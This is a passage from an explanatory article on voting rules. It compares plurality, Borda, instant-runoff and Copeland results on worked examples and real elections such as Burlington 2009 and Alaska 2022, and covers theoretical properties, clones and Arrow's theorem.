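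The philosopher Mathias Risse has disputed this in a series of papers. *Democracy and Social Choice* (Risse 2003) replies to an article in which Saari called Risse's claims anything from questionable to wrong, and the 2005 paper examines the case for Borda in detail. Risse accepts, for the sake of argument, that opposed ballots cancel, because removing a pair takes one vote from each side of every contest. Removing BAC, ACB and CBA, however, takes two votes from B's side of the contest with A and only one from A's. Anyone who thinks a group decision should rest on majorities will see this as throwing away evidence, since the three ballots look like a tie only to someone who already judges options by their average position.

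Risse also rejects the argument about irrational voters. The Borda count requires rankings, so both sides already assume that voters have them. A group that worries about inconsistent answers can ask for rankings and then count the pairwise contests. Saari (2006) answers in *Which is better* that Borda can handle inconsistent voters too. Borda scores are sums of pairwise tallies, so a voter who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A adds the same amount to all three scores.

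That answer is correct, but it weakens the argument about lost information. If Borda needs only the pairwise tallies, it cannot distinguish real rankings from circular preferences any better than Copeland can. Both rules use the same tallies but treat cycles differently. The case for cancelling cycles then rests on symmetry, and Risse seems to be right that symmetry between positions will not persuade someone who cares about majorities. Risse also holds that neither Borda's defenders nor Condorcet's have an argument that should convert the other side.

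No rule can both always elect the Condorcet winner and ignore cyclic sets, according to a theorem of Balinski and Laraki reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia. The 11 ballots show why. On the first five, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must elect A. If the rule also ignores the two cyclic sets, A must still be among the winners on all 11 ballots. But B is the Condorcet winner on all 11, so the rule must elect B alone.

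A weaker condition requires an option that wins in each of two separate groups to win when the groups pool their ballots. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) proves that, with at least eight voters, every rule that elects Condorcet winners still violates this condition for some set of ballots. With seven or fewer voters, some of these rules satisfy it.

### Narrow majorities against broad support

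The same conflict is easier to see with venues C and D. D wins each of its three contests by one vote. C loses only to D, and under Borda its 9 to 4 win over B more than makes up for that loss.

Suppose that D beats C by g votes. C still finishes ahead of D on Borda points if the sum of its margins against the remaining options exceeds D's by more than 2g. The factor is two because the contest between them adds g to D's total margin and subtracts g from C's. Here g is 1. The two venues have equal margins against A, but C beats B by 5 votes and D beats B by only 1. C's sum is therefore 4 higher than D's, which is more than 2, so C wins the Borda count.

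This kind of disagreement therefore occurs only when the Condorcet winner beats the Borda winner narrowly and the Borda winner does much better against some third option. Here the third option is B, which is not a serious rival to either venue under Borda or Copeland, and C's advantage comes entirely from its larger lead over B. A supporter of D can fairly ask why that lead should matter when the choice is between C and D. A supporter of C can answer that the ballots put C well above B and D only just above it, and that this difference is evidence of how the group regards C and D.

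The margins also show the cyclic pattern again. D beats C by 1 and C beats B by 5, so D would beat B by 6 if the margins added up, but it wins by only 1. The Condorcet part among these three venues is (1 + 5 − 1)/3, or 5/3, and removing it puts C ahead of D by 2/3 of a vote. The ballots also show the cycle. Without A, the rankings are 3 DCB, 4 CDB, 4 BDC and 2 CBD. Two complete sets of DCB, CBD and BDC cancel, and C beats D by 4 to 3 on the remaining seven ballots.

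With three options, "narrow majorities" and "cyclic ballots" describe the same cause of the rules picking different winners. Narrow majorities are easier to see in the pairwise table, but describing the cause as cyclic ballots shows where the dispute between Saari and Risse applies.

### When there is no Condorcet winner

A large enough cyclic part reverses a second contest and leaves no Condorcet winner. In the series that began with 3 ABC and 2 BAC, adding the sixth set does this. B beats A by 14 to 9, A beats C by 17 to 6, and C beats B by 12 to 11. Each option has one win and one loss, so Copeland gives a three-way tie. Borda still elects A by one point, as it has throughout, and instant-runoff elects B. A group that broke the Copeland tie by Borda points would elect A.

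When three options form a cycle, each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so Copeland ties all three. Saari shows that Borda still follows the Basic part of the profile. If the group instead votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

### How many results one profile can give

Four rules can elect at most four different options, but other scoring rules can produce many more results. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives a profile of 3 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA and 4 CBA ballots. If second place is worth s points and first place 1, A gets 5 points, B gets 2 + 7s and C gets 4 + 4s. The ranking then depends on s:

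| Value of second place | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1/4 | ACB |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | CAB |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | CBA |
| Above 2/3 | BCA |

Plurality elects A, Borda elects C, and a rule that lets everyone vote for two options elects B. The same 11 ballots can produce seven different results, including three ties between two options, one at each boundary between the other results.

Scoring rules can produce at most four different rankings without ties from one profile of three options. Saari proves that the maximum for n options is (n − 1) × (n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. That is 18 for four options and more than three million for ten. With four or more options, there are profiles in which every option can finish in every position, from first to last, depending on the scoring rule.

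A second theorem is that, for any number of options from three up, a single set of ballots can make each option win under a different rule. The rules are voting for one option, for two, and so on up to all but one, plus the Borda count. A class handout from Colgate University gives an example with 15 ballots, five options and five rules.

These are statements about what can happen, and the profiles that reach the maximum may be unusual. Saari and Tataru estimated how often the scoring rule matters with three options and a large electorate spread evenly over the six rankings. Counting results with ties as separate results, they found these probabilities:

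| Different results from one profile | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.06 |

The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the ranking in 69% of such elections. The winner changes less often, since many of the changes are lower in the ranking. The assumption of an even spread also makes the elections close, and Saari presents 69% as a figure for close elections.

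Saari also proved that, with three options, any plurality ranking can occur together with any set of pairwise results, so you can't be certain from the plurality ranking alone which option beats which. Borda is the only scoring rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser. It also never ranks a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first. Venue D therefore had to finish above venue A under Borda, however many first-place votes each received.

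### Finding the cause of a split

The following steps identify the cause in most cases:

1. Look for a Condorcet winner in the pairwise table. If there is none, find the cycle and check whether Copeland ties.
2. If there is one but Borda elects something else, compare the margins of the two winners against each other option. Then check whether the margins among the two winners and that option add up.
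3. If plurality or instant-runoff picks another option, cross out opposed ballots in pairs and count again. With three options, also compare the numbers of second places.
4. Find the smallest number of voters who could remove the split by sending a different ranking.

For the venues, the first step identifies D, and the second shows the conflict between C and D already described. In the third step, the 3 ACDB ballots cancel 3 of the BDCA ballots, leaving seven: 3 ADCB, 1 BDCA, 2 CBDA and 1 CDBA. A and C tie with 3 first places each, and instant-runoff elects C. The opposed ballots therefore gave A its clear plurality lead and B its instant-runoff win. Without them, the main dispute is between C and D.

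Swapping two neighboring options on one ballot changes both the pairwise margin between them and the difference in their Borda points by two. Overturning a lead of 1 takes one such ballot, and overturning a lead of 2 or 3 takes two. One colleague could make Borda and Copeland agree on either C or D, since changing ADCB to ACDB would make C win under both rules and changing ACDB to ADCB would make D win under both.

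If colleagues may send any ranking they like, getting all four rules to pick the same venue takes at least one changed ballot for A, two for C, three for B and four for D. For A, the colleague who sent CDBA would send ABCD instead. That change gives A seven first places, 7 to 6 wins over every other venue and a one-point lead on Borda. The Condorcet loser, A, therefore needs the fewest changes, and the Condorcet winner, D, needs the most because it starts with no first places. The number of changed ballots measures how fragile a split between the rules is, but it is a poor guide to which option deserves to win.

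In this table, "more than half" means the next whole number above half, so a gap of 2 requires two ballots. The general figures assume that no third option affects the result, so recounting after the change is worthwhile.

| Rules that split | What to look for in the ballots | Changed ballots that remove the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality, and often instant-runoff, against Borda and Copeland | Opposed ballots, with a compromise option that has many second places and few firsts | For plurality, more than half of the compromise's deficit in first places. For instant-runoff, enough to lift it out of last place. In the 9-ballot example, two and one. |
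| Borda against Copeland, with a Condorcet winner | A narrow win over the Borda winner, and margins that do not add up | More than half of the pairwise margin between the two winners, or of their gap in Borda points. One in the 11-ballot example and one for venues C and D. |
| Copeland ties while other rules name a winner | A majority cycle and no Condorcet winner | With three options, more than half of the smallest margin in the cycle creates a Condorcet winner. One in the 23-ballot example, where changing ACB to BAC makes all four rules elect B. |
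| All four rules differ | Opposed ballots and a cyclic pattern together | Depends on the intended winner. For the venues, one for A, two for C, three for B and four for D. |

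## How often the rules disagree in practice

Researchers have estimated how often voting rules disagree either by assuming a pattern of voting and calculating the probability, or by recounting real rankings under several rules.

### When every ranking is equally likely

The usual assumption is that each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet’s profiles*, give these probabilities for three options and a large electorate:

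| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A Condorcet winner exists | 91.2% |
| Plurality and Borda elect the same option | 75.8% |
| All scoring rules elect the same option | 53.5% |
| All scoring rules elect the same option, and a different one is the Condorcet winner | 1.8% |

The choice of scoring rule changes the winner in 46.5% of cases. Saari and Tataru found that it changes the ranking of the candidates in 69%. The last row of the table covers profiles like Condorcet's 81 ballots.

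*On the probability that all decision rules select the same winner* (2000), by the same three researchers, adds rules that eliminate options and rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. All of these rules agree in 50.1% of cases, according to *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions* by Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski.

These figures almost certainly overstate disagreement. Like Saari and Tataru's 69%, they describe close elections, in which small random differences decide who wins. Real voters share information and tastes, which usually gives some option a lead under every rule. Merlin and colleagues themselves call the assumption behind them "a rather extreme case". McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, treat it as a worst case in which odd results are relatively likely.

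McCune and Wilson also show how much the assumption matters. They calculate that, with three options, the instant-runoff winner has the lowest Borda score 2.8% of the time if every ranking is equally likely, but 1.8% if every possible profile is equally likely, which allows for more lopsided electorates. This also happens in the four-venue example, where Venue B wins the instant-runoff with 17 Borda points, the fewest of any venue.

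Mousseau and colleagues instead assume that voters agree on a left-to-right order of the options, and that moving away from a voter's favorite in either direction always makes an option worse. If all rankings of this kind are equally likely, plurality and Borda both tend to elect the middle option as the electorate grows. With an odd number of options, it is also the Condorcet winner. But treating these rankings as equally likely gives options near the center more first places. If voters' favorites are spread evenly over the options, no option is expected to lead in first places, so chance decides the plurality winner.

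Having more voters does not guarantee that two rules will agree. *How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?* (2025) proves that, under the least favorable preferences its model allows, the chance that two different scoring rules elect different winners does not shrink to zero as the electorate grows, however similar the rules are.

### Rankings from sport, music and statistics

Boehmer and Schaar used real rankings, most of which were not votes. A "ballot" might be one Formula 1 race ranking the drivers, one day's music chart, or one indicator ranking countries. From each of 12 datasets they drew 500 samples, each with 15 options and 30 ballots, and the same ballot could appear more than once in a sample. They compared the winners under several rules, breaking ties by a fixed order.

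A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of the samples. In another 8%, some option lost no contest but tied at least one, which can happen because 30 is even. When there was a Condorcet winner, instant-runoff elected it 94% of the time, and plurality and Borda 88% each. Borda did no better than plurality, which is surprising because Borda uses the whole ranking.

Across all samples, agreement between two rules ranged from 74% for Borda and plurality to 96% for instant-runoff and the top-two runoff. In samples without a Condorcet winner, the two runoff rules still agreed 82% of the time, but agreement between every other pair dropped by 27 to 48 percentage points. In these samples, Borda and Copeland formed one group, and the three rules based on first places (plurality, instant-runoff and the top-two runoff) formed the other. Much of the overall agreement therefore seems to come from rules electing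 the same Condorcet winner when there is one.

The averages also depend on which datasets are included, because each dataset counts equally. In the datasets with the most similar ballots, such as weekly boxing rankings, about 96% of samples had a Condorcet winner. In the city rankings, 37% did. When one existed, plurality elected it 46% of the time and instant-runoff 60%.

The city result comes from a single table that ranks 216 cities on 12 measures of quality of life. All 500 samples reuse those 12 rankings, so the 37% describes one unusual case and is not a rate for a type of decision. It does show what can happen when the "voters" are measures of different things and there is no particular reason for their rankings to agree.

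Earlier studies mostly found that voting rules agree. Boehmer and Schaar argue that this holds only when there is a Condorcet winner or many voters for each option. Their samples had two ballots per option, so each option averaged two first-place votes and a single ballot could easily change the plurality winner. The ratio is not much higher for the 13 colleagues, at 3.25 ballots per venue.

### Union and public elections

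Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, applied nine voting rules to the ballots from 30 British union elections in which voters had to rank every candidate. Seven of the rules, including Borda and Copeland, produced the same winner in each election, even when there were majority cycles. Plurality often elected someone else and instant-runoff occasionally did, but the paper does not give exact numbers.

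The largest collections of ballots from public elections come from places that use instant-runoff or its multi-seat version. FairVote's *Data on RCV* (ranked-choice voting) gives the most recent count for the United States, based on more than 400 single-winner elections since 2004 with enough ballot data to check. Instant-runoff elected the Condorcet winner in all but two, Burlington's 2009 mayoral race and Alaska's special election of August 2022. Two further elections had no Condorcet winner. FairVote campaigns for instant-runoff, so it has an interest in the result, but the two failures it lists are the ones critics usually cite.

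Two misses in 400 elections is a rate of 0.5%, but a miss was impossible in many of them. In about 40% of US races with three or more candidates, one candidate had a majority of first-choice votes in the first round. That candidate is always the Condorcet winner and also wins under plurality and instant-runoff. If the same share applies to the 400, the two misses came from about 240 elections without a first-round majority, or roughly 1 in 120.

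Plurality and instant-runoff disagreed more often. FairVote lists 32 races, 6% of the total, in which the instant-runoff winner did not have the most first-choice votes. Thirty of these winners started in second place and two in third. The two who started third were both Condorcet winners, and a top-two runoff would have eliminated them.

Borda seems to account for the largest disagreement in the US data. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 study by McCune and McCune that compared pairs of rules on US ballots. The lowest agreement, about 76%, was between plurality and a version of Borda. This is close to Boehmer and Schaar's 74% and the calculated 75.8%, but the three figures are based on such different ballots that the match is probably a coincidence.

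According to FairVote's figures, plurality would have elected the Condorcet winner in at least 93% of races. If this also holds for McCune and McCune's elections, races where plurality missed the Condorcet winner account for at most about 7 of the 24 percentage points of disagreement. The Borda version must then have missed the Condorcet winner in about one race in six.

Incomplete ballots are the likely reason. According to McCune and Wilson, 35% of ballots in a typical US election name only one candidate, and the Alaska House District 6 race showed how much the Borda result can depend on how such ballots are scored. In the union elections, where every voter ranked every candidate, Borda and Copeland never elected different candidates.

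All these recounts assume that people would have voted the same way under another rule. That is doubtful for plurality in particular, because some candidates would have stayed out of the race and some voters would have voted for someone other than their favorite.

### Burlington and Alaska

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, in 2009. After the two weakest were eliminated, the Republican Kurt Wright had 37% of the remaining votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss had 34%, and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 29%. Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright in the last round.

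Montroll was the Condorcet winner and therefore wins under Copeland. Among voters who ranked one above the other, about 54% preferred Montroll to Kiss and about 56% preferred Montroll to Wright. Instant-runoff elected Kiss. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) notes that plurality would have elected Wright, so these three rules elect three different people. An averaged Borda count of the last three candidates also elects Montroll. Kiss lost to Montroll by more votes than Kiss beat Wright by, and Wright lost to both.

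Alaska's special election filled a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Fox and Bruyns give the full profile, without write-ins:

| First choice | Nobody else listed | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | First places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | 11,181 | – | 27,165 | 15,488 | 53,834 |
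| Palin | 21,177 | 34,155 | – | 3,678 | 59,010 |
| Peltola | 23,650 | 47,407 | 4,699 | – | 75,756 |

Begich had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated first. Of his ballots, 27,165 went to Palin, 15,488 went to Peltola and 11,181 listed nobody else. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,244 votes to 86,175.

The three pairwise contests follow from the same table:

- Begich beats Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434.
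- Begich beats Palin by 101,241 to 63,709.
- Peltola beats Palin by 91,244 to 86,175.

Begich is therefore the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. The four rules split two against two:

| Rule | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 53,834 | 59,010 | 75,756 | Peltola |
| Instant-runoff, last round | out | 86,175 | 91,244 | Peltola |
| Borda count, averaged | 211,643.5 | 167,299.5 | 186,857 | Begich |
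| Copeland | 2 | 0 | 1 | Begich |

Nearly 30% of the ballots named only one candidate, but this time the method of scoring incomplete ballots doesn't change the Borda winner. Begich also wins the untreated Borda count, with 189,230 points to Peltola's 170,678, and the modified count, with 178,049 to her 147,028.

Both elections are cases of the center squeeze, and the Alaska result was fairly fragile. If 2,589 voters (1.4% of all ballots) out of the 34,155 who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

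*Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2026) considers two rules that use different ballots. Peltola would probably have won if voters could have approved as many candidates as they liked, but Begich would almost certainly have won if voters had scored the candidates and the top two had gone to a runoff.

The two US elections without a Condorcet winner were both very close. In Minneapolis's Ward 2 in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Each of these three also beat both remaining candidates, so they tie under Copeland. Worlobah won the instant-runoff and would have won under plurality, but Arab wins under the averaged Borda count, based on Todd and Volić's margins.

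The other was the 2022 Oakland school board race. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Copeland again ties all three. Hutchinson won the instant-runoff, but Resnick had the most first-place votes and also wins the averaged Borda count on these margins, by only two and a half points.

### What to expect in a small group

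The best evidence on small groups comes from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for running ranked polls. Todd and Volić compared its polls with public elections:

| Data | Elections or polls | Average voters per option | Share with a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 8,588 | 100% |
| US elections | 538 | 17,384 | 99.6% |
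| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 719 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | About 7 | 73.6% |

The figure of 7 for the online polls covers only those with a Condorcet winner, which averaged 9 options and 33 ballots. The people who run these polls may not be typical, but a poll of this size is much closer to a group choosing a venue than to a congressional election. A poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a majority cycle or because two leading options tie, which is common with few ballots.

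If all rankings of three options are equally likely, cycles are less common with three voters than in a large electorate. Three voters can fill in their ballots in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle, so a Condorcet winner exists 94.4% of the time.

When a population leans toward one option, a larger group of voters is more likely to reflect that lean. Suppose that 55% of a large population prefer one option to another. The majority in a random group of 13 will prefer the other option 36% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time in a random group of 1,001. Each additional contest between two options gives a small group another chance to go against the population's preference, and such reversals can create a cycle or change which option is the Condorcet winner.

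Instant-runoff's near-perfect record in US elections is therefore a poor guide for a committee. Combining the online polls with Boehmer and Schaar's 30-ballot samples gives a rough estimate for a small group. If 73.6% of polls have a Condorcet winner and plurality elects it 88% of the time, plurality and Copeland would agree on a Condorcet winner in about 65% of polls. The same calculation gives 69% for instant-runoff and Copeland. Both figures are probably too low for a group with only three or four options, because fewer pairwise contests make a cycle less likely. They also exclude cases where the rules agree without a Condorcet winner.

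The division into two groups of rules should carry over better, because it comes from how the rules count, not the size of the electorate. It appears in the sports and music data, and the union elections and Alaska fit it. If a small group has a Condorcet winner, most rules will probably elect that candidate, though plurality is more likely than instant-runoff to elect someone else. If there is no Condorcet winner, the choice of rule is likely to matter much more.

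Disagreements that depend on a narrow majority should also be more common in small groups. If each of 13 people is equally likely to prefer either of two options, 42% of contests will end 7 to 6, as all three of venue D's did. With 10,001 voters, the chance of a one-vote margin is under 2%.

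## Which properties each rule satisfies and violates

A group that picks a voting rule before seeing the ballots needs to know how the rule behaves on every possible set of ballots. Voting theorists describe this behavior with properties, such as "raising the winner on a ballot never makes it lose". A rule satisfies a property only if the property holds for every set of ballots, so each "yes" below requires a proof, but one counterexample, however unusual, is enough for a "no".

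| Property | Plurality | Borda count | Instant-runoff | Copeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An option that a majority puts first always wins | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Condorcet winner always wins | No | No | No | Yes |
| The Condorcet loser never wins | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An option never wins if every ballot ranks the same rival above it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting a losing option never changes the result | No | No | No | Only with a Condorcet winner |
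| Adding clones of one option never helps or hurts the others | No | No | Yes, apart from some ties | Only with a Condorcet winner |
| Raising the winner on a ballot never makes it lose | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turning up to vote never gets a voter a worse result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The order below a voter's favorite never makes the favorite lose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An option that wins in two separate groups wins when they pool their ballots | Yes | Yes | No | No |
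| Reversing every ballot never elects the same single winner | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Two published comparisons agree with these entries wherever they cover the same rule and property. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal 2010) checks 17 procedures against 14 paradoxes. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit 2023) covers clones and reversed ballots but leaves out the Borda count.

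### Majorities

If more than half of the voters put the same option first, plurality elects it because it has the most first places, instant-runoff elects it at the first count, and Copeland elects it because it beats every rival. The Borda count can elect a different option. In the earlier example of 3 ABC and 2 BCA ballots, three of the five voters put A first, but B wins by one point. In Felsenthal's example, 51 of 100 voters rank ABC, 48 rank BCA and one ranks CBA, and B beats A by 148 points to 102. A defender of Borda can reply that nearly half of these voters put A last and almost everyone finds B acceptable. Felsenthal regards the failure as bad enough to rule Borda out.

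Copeland is the only one of the four rules that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. On the venue ballots, D is the Condorcet winner, but the other three rules elect a different option. Because of this guarantee, Copeland may elect an option with very few first places. McCune and Wilson point out that rules that elect Condorcet winners often elect the option with the fewest first places, which instant-runoff never does.

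Plurality is the only one of the four rules that can elect a Condorcet loser, as it does with venue A. Borda cannot, because a Condorcet loser always scores below average. With n voters and m options, each ballot awards m(m − 1)/2 points, so the average score is n(m − 1)/2. An option's Borda score is the sum of its votes in its m − 1 head-to-head contests, and a Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each. Its score is therefore below average, so some other option must score above average and beat it. For the venues, the average is 19.5 and A has 18.

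The same argument puts a Condorcet winner above the average, which is why it can never finish last under Borda.

Instant-runoff and Copeland never elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses head-to-head to every other option. An instant-runoff winner ends the count with a majority over the options still in it, so it beats at least one of them head-to-head. Under Copeland, a Condorcet loser scores zero, and each of its rivals scores at least one for beating it.

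None of the four rules elects y when every voter prefers x to y. Head-to-head against any third option, x gets at least as many votes as y, and x also beats y, so x finishes ahead of y under Borda and Copeland. Under plurality, y cannot win because no voter ranks it first. Instant-runoff eliminates options with no first places before any others, so y is eliminated while every ballot still counts for x or an option ranked above x.

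### Deleting an option

A venue might cancel after the colleagues have voted. If it had lost anyway, one would expect the result to stand. These are the winners when the assistant deletes one venue from every ballot and counts again:

| Venue deleted | Plurality | Borda count | Instant-runoff | Copeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A | C | B | D |
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | A | D | D | D |
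| C | A and B tie | D | B | D |
| D | A | C | B | C |

Deleting B changes the Borda winner from C to D, because C's large win over B no longer counts. D then has 14 points and C has 13. Deleting A changes the instant-runoff winner from B to C. C then has six first places, B has four and D has three, so D is eliminated and all its ballots pass to C. Deleting C changes the plurality result to a tie between A and B.

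Copeland still elects D if any losing venue cancels, because D is the Condorcet winner and beats each remaining rival head-to-head. When there is no Condorcet winner, another option's withdrawal can change the result. For example, Copeland ties all three options on the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, but if B withdraws, C beats A by two to one and A no longer shares the win.

Adding a losing candidate can reasonably change which of the others wins. Holliday and Pacuit give an example in which two voters rank the candidates BAC, three rank them ACB and four rank them CBA. A beats C by one vote, B beats A by three and C beats B by five. With only A and C on the ballot, A should win. With B included, they think C should win, because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Including B also shows that most voters prefer B to A.

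They therefore use a narrower definition of a spoiler. Option b is a spoiler for option a if a would win without b and beats b head-to-head, but both lose when b runs. By this definition, B is a spoiler for D under Borda, and A is a spoiler for C under instant-runoff. In public elections, Palin was a spoiler for Begich in Alaska, and Wright was one for Montroll in Burlington.

Copeland has no spoilers in this sense. If option a has the top score and beats the newcomer, a gains a full point. No other existing option can gain more, so only the newcomer could overtake a.

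### Clones and vote splitting

Clones are options that every ballot ranks next to one another. Suppose venue A offers two equally good rooms, A1 and A2. Three of A's six supporters put A1 first, and the other three put A2 first. B now leads under plurality with four first places, while A1, A2 and C have three each. A's supporters still prefer either room to B, but plurality splits their votes between the two rooms.

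The best-known case of vote splitting is the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, where Bush beat Gore by 537 votes (2,912,790 to 2,912,253) and Nader received 97,488. Holliday and Pacuit think it reasonable to assume that Gore would have won without Nader. Gore and Nader were not exact clones, because some voters surely ranked Bush between them.

Borda has the opposite problem. Suppose someone adds a copy of D and every colleague ranks it just below D. D gains 13 points, one from each ballot. C gains only 6, from the ballots that rank it above D and the copy, so D wins 34 to 28.

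Adding copies also works for the other losing venues. One copy of A, ranked just below A on every ballot, makes A the winner by 31 points to 29, even though seven people rank it last. Two copies of B make B the winner by 43 to 40. Whoever draws up the list of options could therefore make any of the four venues win the Borda count without changing anyone's opinion.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that enough clones can overturn any Borda lead between two options if at least one voter prefers the loser. Suppose q voters prefer A, p prefer B, and k clones are added just below B on every ballot. B then gets p(k + 1) + qk points and A gets q(k + 1), so B wins if k + 1 is greater than q/p. When 12 of 13 people prefer A, 12 clones are enough for B to win by 157 points to 156.

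Instant-runoff resists clones because when one is eliminated, its votes pass to another remaining clone. Every ballot ranks the clones together, with no other option between them, so the other options' counts don't change. An option outside the group can be eliminated while several clones remain only if it has fewer first places than each of them. It then also has fewer than their combined total, so it would be eliminated at the same point if a single option replaced the clones. Apart from ties, adding clones therefore doesn't change the order in which the other options are eliminated.

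When venue A is split into two rooms (A1 and A2), D is eliminated first, and then A1, A2 and C tie with three first-place votes each. B wins no matter which of the three is eliminated next.

Some tie-breaking methods remove instant-runoff's protection against clones. If six people prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, A wins. But if two clones replace A and get three first places each, a count that eliminates tied options together removes both clones, and B wins.

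According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), the economist Nicolaus Tideman tested several well-known rules for resistance to clones, and only the transferable vote passed. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues treat this resistance as protection against candidates who strategically enter or leave a race. They also study a stricter condition that requires a rule to choose the right clone as well as the right group of clones.

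Instant-runoff fails this stricter test. With 4 A1-A2-B, 3 A2-A1-B and 4 B-A2-A1 ballots, A2 is eliminated first and A1 wins, although seven of the 11 voters prefer A2 to A1. Four of those seven rank B first, and because B stays in until the end, their preference between the two clones is never counted.

Copeland resists clones when there is a Condorcet winner. Clones of any other option all lose to that winner, and if the winner itself is cloned, each clone beats every outside option, so one of them wins. In a cycle, clones can change the result. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB give a three-way tie with one win each. If a copy of B is added just below B on every ballot, A gets a second win because it also beats the copy, and B gets a second because every voter prefers it to the copy. C still has only one win, so it drops out of the tie.

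With an odd number of ballots, adding copies of a candidate can change the Copeland winner only if there is a majority cycle. With an even number, tied contests can also cause the change. For example, on the two ballots ACB and BAC, A wins with 1½ points to B's 1. If two copies of B are added just below B on each ballot, B wins with 3 points to A's 2½.

### Arrow's theorem

All four rules can change their result when an option leaves or joins, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem explains why a better formula would not fix this. The theorem concerns rules that turn every possible profile into a ranking for the group, with ties allowed. With three or more options, no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

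- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- **No dictator:** no single voter's strict preferences always become the group's.

The full proof is longer, but three voters are enough to show the conflict if the rule also treats all voters alike and all options alike. Suppose they submit the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by two to one. Independence means the group's order of A and B can depend only on that split, and equal treatment means every two-to-one split must have the same outcome. If the larger side always wins, the group places A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle and not a ranking. If the smaller side always wins, the result is the same cycle in reverse. Every two-to-one split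 must therefore produce a tie.

Suppose the ballots are ABC, ABC and CAB. A and B each lead C by two to one. The group must rank both A and B level with C, and therefore level with each other. But all three voters prefer A to B, so the rule violates unanimity.

Independence is the condition that all four rules violate, and Borda's violation is the most visible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank the candidates ABCX, two rank them BCAX and two rank them CABX. Borda puts A first with 15 points, B second with 14 and C third with 13. If the last four voters move X up, to BCXA and CXAB, C comes first with 13, B second with 12 and A third with 11. The order of A, B and C has reversed, although no voter has changed how they rank those three against each other and X is still last.

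Pairwise majorities satisfy all three conditions of Arrow's theorem whenever they form a ranking, and fail only when they form a cycle. Cycles do not occur if, for example, every voter judges the options by their place on a single left-to-right scale. The theorem also covers only rules that start from rankings. Felsenthal exempts rules based on grades, although voters may grade the same option differently when the list of options changes.

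Brams and Fishburn conclude in *Voting Procedures* (2002) that no procedure can be perfect, so the task is to find ones that follow voters' wishes as faithfully as possible.

### Raising the winner

It seems obvious that an option should not lose because someone ranks it higher. Plurality and Borda satisfy this because moving an option up can never lower its score or raise another option's. Copeland also satisfies it because moving an option up can only help it in its head-to-head contests and doesn't affect contests between other options.

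Instant-runoff can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these 17 ballots:

| Ballots | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | ABC | ABC |
| 5 | CAB | CAB |
| 4 | BCA | BCA |
| 2 | BAC | ABC |

At first, A and B have six first-place votes each and C has five. C is eliminated, its ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. Then the last two voters move A from second place to first. A now has eight first-place votes, C five and B four, so B is eliminated instead. Its four ballots pass to C, which beats A by 9 to 8.

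A loses because its two new supporters came from B, which A would have beaten in the last round. B is eliminated after losing their votes, so A faces C instead. This failure can occur only when a few ballots can change which options reach the last round.

Peltola won the 2022 Alaska special election under instant-runoff, but she could have lost it by gaining first-place votes. Suppose that 6,000 of the voters who listed only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have fallen to 53,010 first-place votes, below Begich's 53,834, and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,989 to 85,434.

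Felsenthal reports that Burlington's 2009 election had the same defect. In 2010 the city replaced instant-runoff with a top-two runoff, which also has the defect.

### Turning up to vote

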